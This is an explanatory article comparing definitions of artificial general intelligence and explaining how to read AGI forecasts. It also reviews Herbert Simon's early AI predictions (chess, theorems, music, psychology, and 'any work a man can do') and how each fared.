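# Is artificial general intelligence near? Herbert Simon's early predictions and today's sceptics and optimists

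## What is artificial general intelligence, and what would count as near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task. Chess programs are narrow, and so is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that biologists use to predict the shapes of proteins. There is no agreement on which tasks an AGI would have to do or which humans it would have to match, and much of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive is about those two questions.

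*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel for the title of a book, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg recalls in a podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), that he wanted a name for a field of study devoted to the old hope of a machine that could reason, write poetry and do maths. A typical system at the time did one narrow task, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, as if the term named a thing rather than a field. That use required a definition,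 and Legg now thinks it was perhaps a mistake not to have supplied one.

In the 1950s and 1960s, much of the work towards such a machine went into symbolic AI. A programmer represents facts as explicit symbols and writes rules that the program uses to combine them. For example, a program can conclude that Socrates is mortal from the fact that he is a man and the rule that every man is mortal. Anyone can check the steps, but a weakness of this approach is that somebody has to supply the facts and rules.

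A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the network predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word a little more likely next time. Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions and use tools such as a web browser.

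Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters. Legg expects it to be only part of the answer. His example is continual learning, which means learning from new experience after training has ended and retaining what is learned. People do this all the time, but he said in December 2025 that AI systems did not do it well. He suggests that a system might store new information in a separate memory, and that a later process might train it back into the underlying model. More data alone would not achieve this, because it requires a change to the system's design.

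### How the meaning slipped

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), the journalist George Musser describes how the meaning of AGI changed once business leaders adopted the term. The researchers who first embraced it were interested in generality. They expected machines to pass the human level sooner or later and saw nothing special in that level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". Many people now say AGI when they mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far beyond human ability, or when they are wondering whether a machine is conscious.

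Generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further, arguing that AGI arrived with language models. He grants that an LLM trains on a single task, predicting the next word, but says that doing this well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. A model that has mastered it, he argues, can do an open-ended range of things nobody trained it to do. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared AGI on these grounds in 2023. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn better from it, whereas today's models have to take in the entire internet. Generality may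 also come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels instead of a choice between "narrow" and "general".

Some definitions of AGI have also become less demanding. According to *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a reasonable definition is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters usually rely on a much weaker one. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

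### Four definitions

Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median (middle-ranked) human on most cognitive tasks. The word "most" is imprecise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same criticism of the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work but doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most".

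Burnell and colleagues propose a way to measure AI systems against human abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and would test a system on each with tasks its developers have not seen. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests. A system that scored above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of these people, while a score below the median on even one would indicate a significant weakness. So far this is only a plan, and the researchers themselves find large gaps in the existing tests, including those for learning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities that well-educated people frequently have as its standard, and deliberately leaves out motor skills and economic value.

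Legg himself defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. His definition resembles the DeepMind report's but omits the word "most". Legg would first test the system on a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which typical human performance is known. A single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would have a month or two to look inside the system and search for any cognitive task that people can typically do but it cannot. If the team found none, Legg would accept that, for practical purposes, minimal AGI had arrived. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new physics and writing great symphonies.

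The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, objects that setting the bar at typical human performance changes the standard he and Legg had set in an earlier public discussion. Legg sets the bar low because a higher one would exclude many people, whom everyone regards as generally intelligent. That seems a good reason to call a system that meets it "general". But minimal AGI is not what most people are excited or frightened about, and Legg himself says it need not revolutionise the world.

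The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, sets a much harder test. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional (someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues) in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against how people performed in 2025, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

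Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in the 1960s that machines would be capable of "any work a man can do" within twenty years. Simon's idea of work included physical work. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes a 1960 essay in which Simon lists people's greatest remaining advantages over machines as flexible problem-solving, flexible use of the senses and hands, and legs that can cross rough terrain. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) discusses a similar idea from Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, who proposed an "employment test" based on the jobs people are paid to do. Physical ability is still part of the argument. In January 2026, the head of Google DeepMind defined AGI as all the cognitive capabilities of humans, up to those of Einstein and Mozart, and then added physical intelligence, according to Marcus (2026) in *Sir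 Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

### One system, four verdicts

A hypothetical system can prove new theorems, and it does other desk tasks about as well as an ordinary adult. But after a month in an unfamiliar office, it has learned nothing about how the place works. It also has no body, so it cannot repair a roof.

If AGI means the median human level on most cognitive tasks, this system is probably an AGI. It falls short at learning a job, but it does well enough on a great many other tasks, and roofing does not count because it is physical work. Burnell and colleagues would still report a significant weakness, because learning is one of their ten faculties. So even under this definition, the answer depends on whether one counts tasks or faculties.

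By Legg's definition, the system is plainly not an AGI. He gives nearly the same example of a new employee, whom nobody expects to know everything at the start but who has to learn the job over time. The theorems don't count in the system's favour, since typical people cannot prove them, and the roof doesn't count against it.

The invented system also fails the Forecasting Research Institute's test, though less directly. That test measures performance on tasks, so a system that finished training already good at every job could pass without learning any job afterwards. But the invented system is only ordinary at most jobs, well short of the 90th percentile. Many jobs also depend on things a worker can learn only on the spot, such as which client expects a phone call. If tasks that require such knowledge made up more than a tenth of any one occupation, the system would fail the test on those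 alone.

A system might pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test and still fail Legg's, so the institute's test is not simply a stricter version of his. Legg mentions that AI systems can misjudge which of two cars in a picture is bigger when the bigger one is further away. Few jobs depend on that judgement, but a system fails Legg's test if it has even one such gap in ordinary cognition.

The invented system doesn't fit Simon's phrase because it can't learn office jobs as well as a typical recruit and can't repair roofs. Suppose engineers now fix the first shortcoming, and then the second.

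| Definition | As described | Learns office jobs | Also repairs roofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median human level, most cognitive tasks | Probably AGI | AGI | AGI |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not AGI | AGI, if testers find no other gap | No change |
| Forecasting Research Institute's test | Not AGI | Not AGI: a typical recruit is no top professional | No change |
| Simon's "any work a man can do" | Not AGI | Not AGI | Not AGI: roofing is one trade among many |

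After the first improvement one person could announce AGI and another could deny it without disagreeing about a single fact.

### How to read a forecast

A forecast of AGI needs an event, a probability and a date, and it often has a condition, but headlines tend to give only the date.

A forecast of AGI depends on what the forecaster means by the term. Legg says that people whose dates are far from his often turn out to be using another definition, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what is going to happen. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition in a well-known AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so it could exclude an AI that can do remote office work. It also doesn't require an AI to carry out long tasks or have new scientific insights, so an AI could meet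 it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

"Near" also needs a date. Simon allowed twenty years, while most people who call AGI near today mean within a few years. A fair reading is within five years, which from late 2026 means by the end of 2031.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, a 50% chance by the end of 2040 and a 75% chance by 2070, with the remaining 25% for later or never. Her median forecast, the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2040. She must also give it at least a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, which is surely enough to call it "possibly near". She would reject "probably near", which requires more than 50%. A newspaper might report that she expects AGI in 2040, which would make her sound as if she disagreed with anyone who calls it "possibly near".

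Her median of 2040 also doesn't show which years she thinks are most likely. She puts 20 percentage points on the three years or so to the end of 2029, which is more than six points a year, and 30 points on the next eleven years, which is less than three a year. If she spreads the points evenly within each period, her most likely single years all fall before 2030. A colleague with the same median might give only 2% by 2029 and think it foolish to call AGI near. A panel's median is just its middle answer, so a panel with a median of 2040 can include both of them.

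A conditional forecast holds only if some stated assumption is true. Suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2032 if computing power keeps growing at its present rate, and a 5% chance if it does not. If they think the growth has a 60% chance of continuing, their overall forecast is 26% (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5%). Quoting the 40% without its condition therefore overstates their forecast by about half.

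This happens easily with real surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave 2050 as the year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median probability that it does was 80%. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%, rather than 50%. This figure is rough, because the medians of two separate questions need not multiply exactly. The date the experts gave was also for when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the panel may take some time to agree.

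## What did Herbert Simon predict, and on what evidence?

Herbert Simon made his famous forecasts on two occasions. In 1957 he said computers would do four specific things within ten years. In a book published in the 1960s, he claimed machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

Simon studied how people in organisations make decisions before he turned to computers. He later won the Nobel prize in economics and shared the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing, with his collaborator Allen Newell. On 14 November 1957 he spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, to people who used mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. When Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, they made clear that the content was Newell's as well as Simon's.

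### The four predictions

Simon told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which can be stated explicitly in numbers and solved with known, practicable computations. In long excerpts on the blog Conversable Economist, he explains what can make a problem ill-structured. Its main ingredients may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague, since nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Or there may be no practicable way to compute the answer, which Simon thought was true of most practical problems. He said most of an executive's decisions were closer to ill-structured problems, so senior managers still relied on judgement and intuition.

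His news was that computers had begun to solve ill-structured problems too. They did it with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest promising steps without guaranteeing an answer. A program that uses heuristic search tries those steps first instead of trying every possible one. Simon said that with the right program any large, fast computer could now show intuition, insight and learning. He called these "very strong assertions" and warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. But research was moving quickly, and on that basis he predicted that within ten years, which means by late 1967:

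1. A computer will be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules bar it from competition.
2. A computer will discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

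The blog's copy of the fourth prediction breaks off after "qualitative statements", which leaves it almost meaningless. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. The prediction is about how psychologists would work, whereas the other three are about what machines would be able to do. Simon thought that a program which solved problems the way people do was itself a theory of human thinking, just as a set of equations can be a theory in physics. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted such a theory to predict how a person would perform on a given task and explain which mental processes the person used.

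In the same address, Simon made the much larger claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is close to the modern idea of AGI, though it covers only the range of problems machines can handle, not how well they handle them. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, finds it unclear what Simon meant. He thinks that, alongside the ten-year predictions, it sounds as if Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades. Simon gave no date for this claim, so it is unfair to hold it to the 1967 deadline of his ten-year predictions.

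### The evidence in 1957

The programs Simon described were all small. One, by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors from customers' specifications. Another computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play chess at a basic level. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music in what Simon believed was the counterpoint of Palestrina, a sixteenth-century composer. He relied on "a competent judge", who had told him that the music was aesthetically interesting.

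Some of the predictions went much further beyond this evidence than others. For the music prediction to come true, critics in general would have to agree with what one judge already thought. For the chess prediction, a machine would have to go from the rudiments of the game to the world title in ten years. Simon could support the theorem prediction by pointing to a program he had helped to write.

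### How Logic Theorist found a proof

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote Logic Theorist to find proofs in symbolic logic. Checking a proof only requires confirming that each step follows the rules, but finding one is much harder, because the rules allow many steps at each point and most do not lead to a proof.

Logic Theorist worked backwards. It started from the theorem and looked for some other statement that would be enough to prove it, then did the same for that statement. It stopped when it reached a theorem it already had or an axiom, which is a statement that the system accepts without proof. It had three main methods:

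- **Substitution.** The program takes a known statement and replaces its letters with other expressions, to turn it into the statement it needs. It can also exchange an expression for its definition.
- **Detachment.** To prove B, the program finds a known statement of the form "A implies B" and tries to prove A.
- **Chaining.** To prove "A implies C", the program finds a known statement "A implies B" and tries to prove "B implies C". It can also start from a known "B implies C" and try to prove "A implies B".

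A short example uses all three. The aim is to prove "p or not p", the law that every statement is either true or false, from three axioms: "(p or p) implies p", "q implies (p or q)" and "(p or q) implies (q or p)". By definition, "p implies q" means "(not p) or q".

1. Substitution alone cannot turn any of the axioms into "p or not p". But the third axiom has the right shape after the word "implies". With "not p" in place of p, and p in place of q, it becomes "((not p) or p) implies (p or not p)". By detachment, it is now enough to prove "(not p) or p".
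2. By definition, "(not p) or p" is the same as "p implies p".
3. With p in place of q, the second axiom becomes "p implies (p or p)". By chaining, it is now enough to prove "(p or p) implies p".
4. That is the first axiom, so the search is over. The same steps in reverse order are a proof.

Newell and his colleagues tested the program on the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Logic Theorist proved 38 of them, or 73%. It discovered these proofs in the sense that nobody had given them to it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that Newell and Simon named the program as co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it. But Whitehead and Russell had proved all 52 theorems decades earlier, and these were among the most elementary in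 the book. Since the program failed to prove 14 of them, it was still far from proving an important new theorem.

Simon's confidence came from what he thought the program had in common with people. Newell had been fascinated since his student days by the mathematician George Pólya, who taught heuristic methods for solving problems. According to *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), Newell took every class Pólya gave. Simon had already argued that people make decisions with limited time and knowledge, so they settle for an option that is good enough. In the summer of 1954, Simon learned to program an IBM 701, and later that summer he began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Newell and Simon later called the full version of this idea the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that a physical system that processes symbols, such as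 a digital computer, has everything general intelligence requires, and that nothing could be generally intelligent without the ability to process symbols.

If that is right, a program that proves theorems by heuristic search already does what people do when they think, and researchers mainly have to extend it to other subjects. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field that says many early researchers similarly believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Simon's predictions depended heavily on this assumption, and a handful of programs, each built for one kind of problem, could not test it.

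### Bellman's objection

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had introduced dynamic programming, a way of solving a large problem by breaking it into stages, objected within months. He worked at the Rand Corporation, a research institute with which Newell and Shaw were also associated. In *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) offered a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions."

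Bellman's more serious complaint was about language. Simon had said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and Bellman thought it irresponsible to use such words of machines without carefully stating what they meant. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Reply*, summed up his charges against their predictions as incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn. They wrote that they had not explained the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

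The reply is clear, but it makes the evidence look weaker. Logic Theorist could use theorems it had already proved to prove others, which one may reasonably call learning, but a person who learns a trade does much more. By insisting on the human sense of the word, Simon and Newell committed themselves to the larger claim, which their programs did not support. Bellman's objection doesn't apply to the chess prediction, since anyone can check who holds the title, but it is harder to dismiss for the claim about the "visible future".

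### The General Problem Solver

Logic Theorist's three methods applied only to logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon therefore wrote a second program, the General Problem Solver, which separated its problem-solving method from the subject matter. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958, more than a year after the address, so it was not part of the published evidence for the ten-year predictions.

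The program compared the current state with the goal and picked out a difference between them. It then looked in a table for an action, called an operator, that reduces that kind of difference. If it could apply the operator, it did so and compared again. Otherwise, it set a new goal of reaching a state in which the operator would work.

Someone planning a journey reasons in much the same way. Suppose a woman at home in Pittsburgh wants to be at a meeting in New York. The difference between where she is and where she wants to be is a few hundred miles, which a plane can cover. But she first has to get to the airport, so that becomes her new goal. The difference is now a few miles, which a taxi can cover. At the airport, she can return to her first plan. In the program's work on logic, the goal was to turn one expression into another, and the differences were things like an extra letter or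 terms in the wrong order.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe Logic Theorist as reducing differences too, but this became the central method in the General Problem Solver. The method didn't depend on any one subject, but for each new subject a person still had to describe the possible states, the operators and the differences that mattered. The program was therefore some evidence that one method could work on many kinds of problem, but much weaker evidence that a machine could take up a new kind of problem unaided.

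### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). Muehlhauser dates the claim to 1960, the year for which he lists Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision*. A reading list on the web page *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* treats the two books as one work with two titles. They can't be identical, because the 1960 book has 50 pages and the 1965 book has 111, but the longer book may well include the shorter one. Most likely Simon wrote the sentence in 1960 and reprinted it in 1965, though only comparing the two texts would confirm this. The twenty years ended in 1980 or 1985, depending on which date is used.

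Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate the claim because they leave out its context. Simon was discussing which jobs people would hold in twenty years. He expected them to keep their greatest comparative advantage in the problem-solving and work on rough ground that Langlois mentions, and in some services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have had human-level AI in mind.

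This doesn't quite follow, because comparative advantage is about relative ability. Suppose that in an hour a machine can either check 100 invoices or dig two trenches, while a person can either check ten invoices or dig one trench. The machine is better at both jobs, but it is ten times as good at invoices and only twice as good at trenches, so it makes sense to give the machine the invoices and the person the trenches. The person has a comparative advantage in digging even though the machine digs better. So Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do any work and that people would still have jobs. He makes the distinction himself, opening the sentence about twenty years with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically".

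In context, Simon was not forecasting a world without human workers. He offered little new evidence in that passage. He called his study of future occupations "armchair analysis", and for the technological claim he referred readers to his earlier arguments.

### What Simon's contemporaries expected

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, had made a more modest forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He imagined a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, compared with 50% for random guessing. Turing was therefore predicting that by about 2000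 machines would fairly often mislead people in a short conversation, which is far less than doing any work a person can do.

Others made predictions closer to Simon's. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. His guess assumed that someone would build such a brain within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the year when machines would lead an explosive development in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in 1994, give or take ten years.

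Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon agreed. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that means the 1990s.

Minsky probably did not make a more startling forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. He denied the quotation at once and later said that the reporter, Brad Darrach, had made it up. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the article's other quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also found plain errors in the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly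 exaggerates the abilities of a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky may still have said something similar, but the quotation is too doubtful to count as one of his forecasts.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was much less sure about dates. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) argued for computers that would work in close partnership with people. Licklider reported that a group studying the US Air Force's future needs had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Counted from 1960, this would put the end of the partnership between 1975 and 2465.

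Others were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success", and that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer. At the same discussion, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

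The earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Simon's time scale was therefore a minority view among these specialists, though they had already seen his first ten-year deadline pass.

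## What became of each prediction?

Simon's ten years ended on 14 November 1967, and none of the four predictions had clearly come true by then. Computers have since fulfilled the chess and theorem predictions, and probably the music one, though Simon's wording leaves room to argue. Psychologists never turned most of their theories into programs, and machines still can't do every kind of work a person can do.

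| Prediction | At the deadline | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | False | A computer beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Important new theorem | False, as far as anyone has shown | True by 1996, if the theorem counts as important |
| Music that critics value | Unproven | Probably true, but nobody has agreed on a test |
| Most psychological theories as programs | False | False, except on a very loose reading |
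| Any work a man can do (by 1980 or 1985) | False | Still false in October 2026 |

### Chess

In November 1966, a year before the deadline, Richard Greenblatt of MIT began writing a chess program called Mac Hack. The following January, he and his colleagues entered it in a weekend tournament at a Boston chess club, using a teletype connected by telephone to their computer. The program lost four games and drew one. A report from the time, reprinted on the blog Chess for All Ages (2017), credits it with "a couple of pretty combinations" but calls it a beginner.

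Mac Hack soon improved. According to billwall's *MacHack Attack*, it had an official rating of 1493 at the end of 1967 and 1529 at the end of 1968, when the US Chess Federation average was around 1500. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt puts national masters between 2200 and 2400, and international masters above that. Under the standard rating formula, which counts a win as one point and a draw as half, Mac Hack at 1493 could expect about half a point from a hundred games against an opponent rated 2400, and the world champion was stronger than that. In its best tournament, according to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, it performed at a level of 1820, well short of a master.

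The program did beat Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher and prominent critic of AI, after people at the laboratory invited him to play. Accounts differ on what he had said about computer chess. CASTAC and billwall report that he thought a computer could not beat even a child. Simon remembered a milder remark in an interview, Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994). He said Dreyfus had seemed pleased that a ten-year-old beat the early program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. That remark was about one program's result rather than a forecast.

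According to billwall, Dreyfus was losing when he found a move that threatened the computer's queen. Mac Hack kept checking his king until it could force an exchange of queens, and eventually checkmated him in the middle of the board. Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers", meaning weak players. If Dreyfus had made the stronger claim, the game refuted it. But a win over a weak amateur did very little to support the prediction about the world title.

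It took another thirty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion in a match. In February 1996, the champion Garry Kasparov lost his first game against IBM's Deep Blue but won the match 4–2, as Horgan recounts in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. An improved Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, thirty-nine and a half years after Simon's address.

Even then, Deep Blue had won a match, not the title. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of the championship. He was right that the win did not fulfil the prediction as worded, but the objection matters less now because chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player.

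Simon cared a great deal about how a computer would win, though his prediction didn't specify a method. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write that he predicted the win but not how it would happen, since he had expected programs to use the methods of human experts. One of Deep Blue's programmers said the machine won "through sheer speed of calculation". Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata disagreed in their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). Deep Blue's speed had only doubled between the two matches, and with four or five moves to consider at each turn, doubling the speed lets a program look less than half a turn further ahead. They therefore credited most of the improvement to better chess knowledge, such as knowing that a bishop is worth more with some arrangements of pawns than with others.

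That may well explain why the machine was better in 1997 than in 1996, but not how either version came close to Kasparov's level. Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, while Simon thought grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 possibilities. He and Munakata accepted that the machine's basic strategy was not meant to imitate a person.

### An important new theorem

Simon told Stewart that a computer had proved a significant theorem within the ten years, but he didn't name the theorem. This was also easier than his 1957 prediction that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem that was both important and new. Before the address, Logic Theorist had proved only old theorems.

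Later programs came closer. *Machinery of the Mind* describes one by Douglas Lenat that ran unattended for several nights and arrived at addition, multiplication and prime numbers. Without being told, it also discovered that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, though mathematicians had long known this theorem.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. The theorem was important, and their computer checked nearly two thousand configurations, which no person could have done by hand. But the computer didn't discover the proof, since Appel and Haken devised the argument that reduced the problem to those configurations.

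The Robbins problem is a better candidate. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether a certain short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Nobody could answer until 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved that it is. McCune chose the problem and set up the search, but the program found the steps of the proof. If the result counts as important, the prediction came true 29 years late, but its importance is debatable because it settled a well-known puzzle in a small area of algebra.

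There may soon be less dispute about whether a computer has proved an "important" theorem. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which was also behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The manuscripts include a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes this check is very unlikely to have a gap, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Independent mathematicians have not had time to referee so many papers, so for now the results are OpenAI's own claims, and some are much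 better supported than others.

### Music

The music Simon mentioned in his address was almost certainly the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had produced with the University of Illinois computer. Simon later used it as evidence that his prediction had come true. He told Stewart that he had played recordings of the suite and a later work, the *Computer Cantata*, to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and that the musicians found the music aesthetically interesting.

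Hiding the source was sensible, but Simon chose the listeners, and he doesn't report how many there were or what else they heard. His prediction also required critics to find "considerable aesthetic value" in the music, which is a higher standard than finding it interesting. If the *Illiac Suite* did meet that standard, the prediction had already come true when he made it.

David Cope, a composer in California, wrote a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which analysed a composer's works and recombined their patterns into new pieces. In a harder test at the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience took the program's imitation of Bach for real Bach, and a human composer's imitation for the computer's. That is impressive, although much of the value of a good imitation comes from the composer being imitated.

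Today's systems can fool most people with songs in popular styles. In a 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos, 97% of listeners failed to tell AI-generated songs from human ones. But listeners who can't tell two songs apart may find both dull. Some critics would very likely praise a computer's music now if they didn't know its origin, which would satisfy a generous reading of the prediction. Simon didn't specify how many critics had to agree, so a stricter reading could require more of them.

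### Psychology

The fourth prediction failed by a wide margin in 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter because its co-founder George Miller favoured the new approach. As late as 1969, the centre had simulated no mental processes on its computer. In 1965–66 the machine was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance.

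From about 1961, Simon and Newell had money for computer simulation and tried to recruit younger psychologists, but even in Simon's own department most "did not become believers", as he put it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein date the change in psychologists' views to the late 1970s, when personal computers reached psychology laboratories. Simon agreed that psychologists had been slow to change their minds partly because they didn't know computers.

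Psychologists then widely accepted that thinking is a kind of computation, but accepting this is not the same as writing their theories as programs. Simon's wording also allows qualitative statements about programs. If describing memory as a store of limited size counts as such a statement, much of psychology qualified by the 1980s. But on that reading, it is hard to say which theories of memory or reasoning would not qualify.

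Simon told Stewart that one could "quibble about the word *most*", and pointed out that many people accepted the General Problem Solver and several other programs. But those few programs did not amount to most theories. Newell seems to have been less satisfied. In 1973 he complained that psychologists kept explaining behaviour with pairs of opposites, such as nature and nurture, and that matters only became "muddier and muddier". According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he increasingly worked on the limitations that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. The work was still unfinished when he published *Unified Theories of Cognition* in 1990.

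### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's twenty years ended in 1980 or 1985. *Computer Intelligence* (Staples, 1983) reports a talk in which he gave a fair picture of the state of AI between those dates. He described expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from a large store of specialist knowledge. One of them, Caduceus, was good enough at diagnosis that he thought a physician with a difficult case should consult it. Others helped chemists find ways to make a given molecule.

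Robots were much further behind. Simon said that building a machine that could look round a room and count the people in it was at or beyond the limits of the technology. Robots needed smooth floors, and engineers had not yet built arms that could pick up an egg without breaking it. He thought people had oversold robotics in the short run. He said one of the big lessons of AI was that it is "much easier to automate a college professor or a businessman" than a bulldozer operator.

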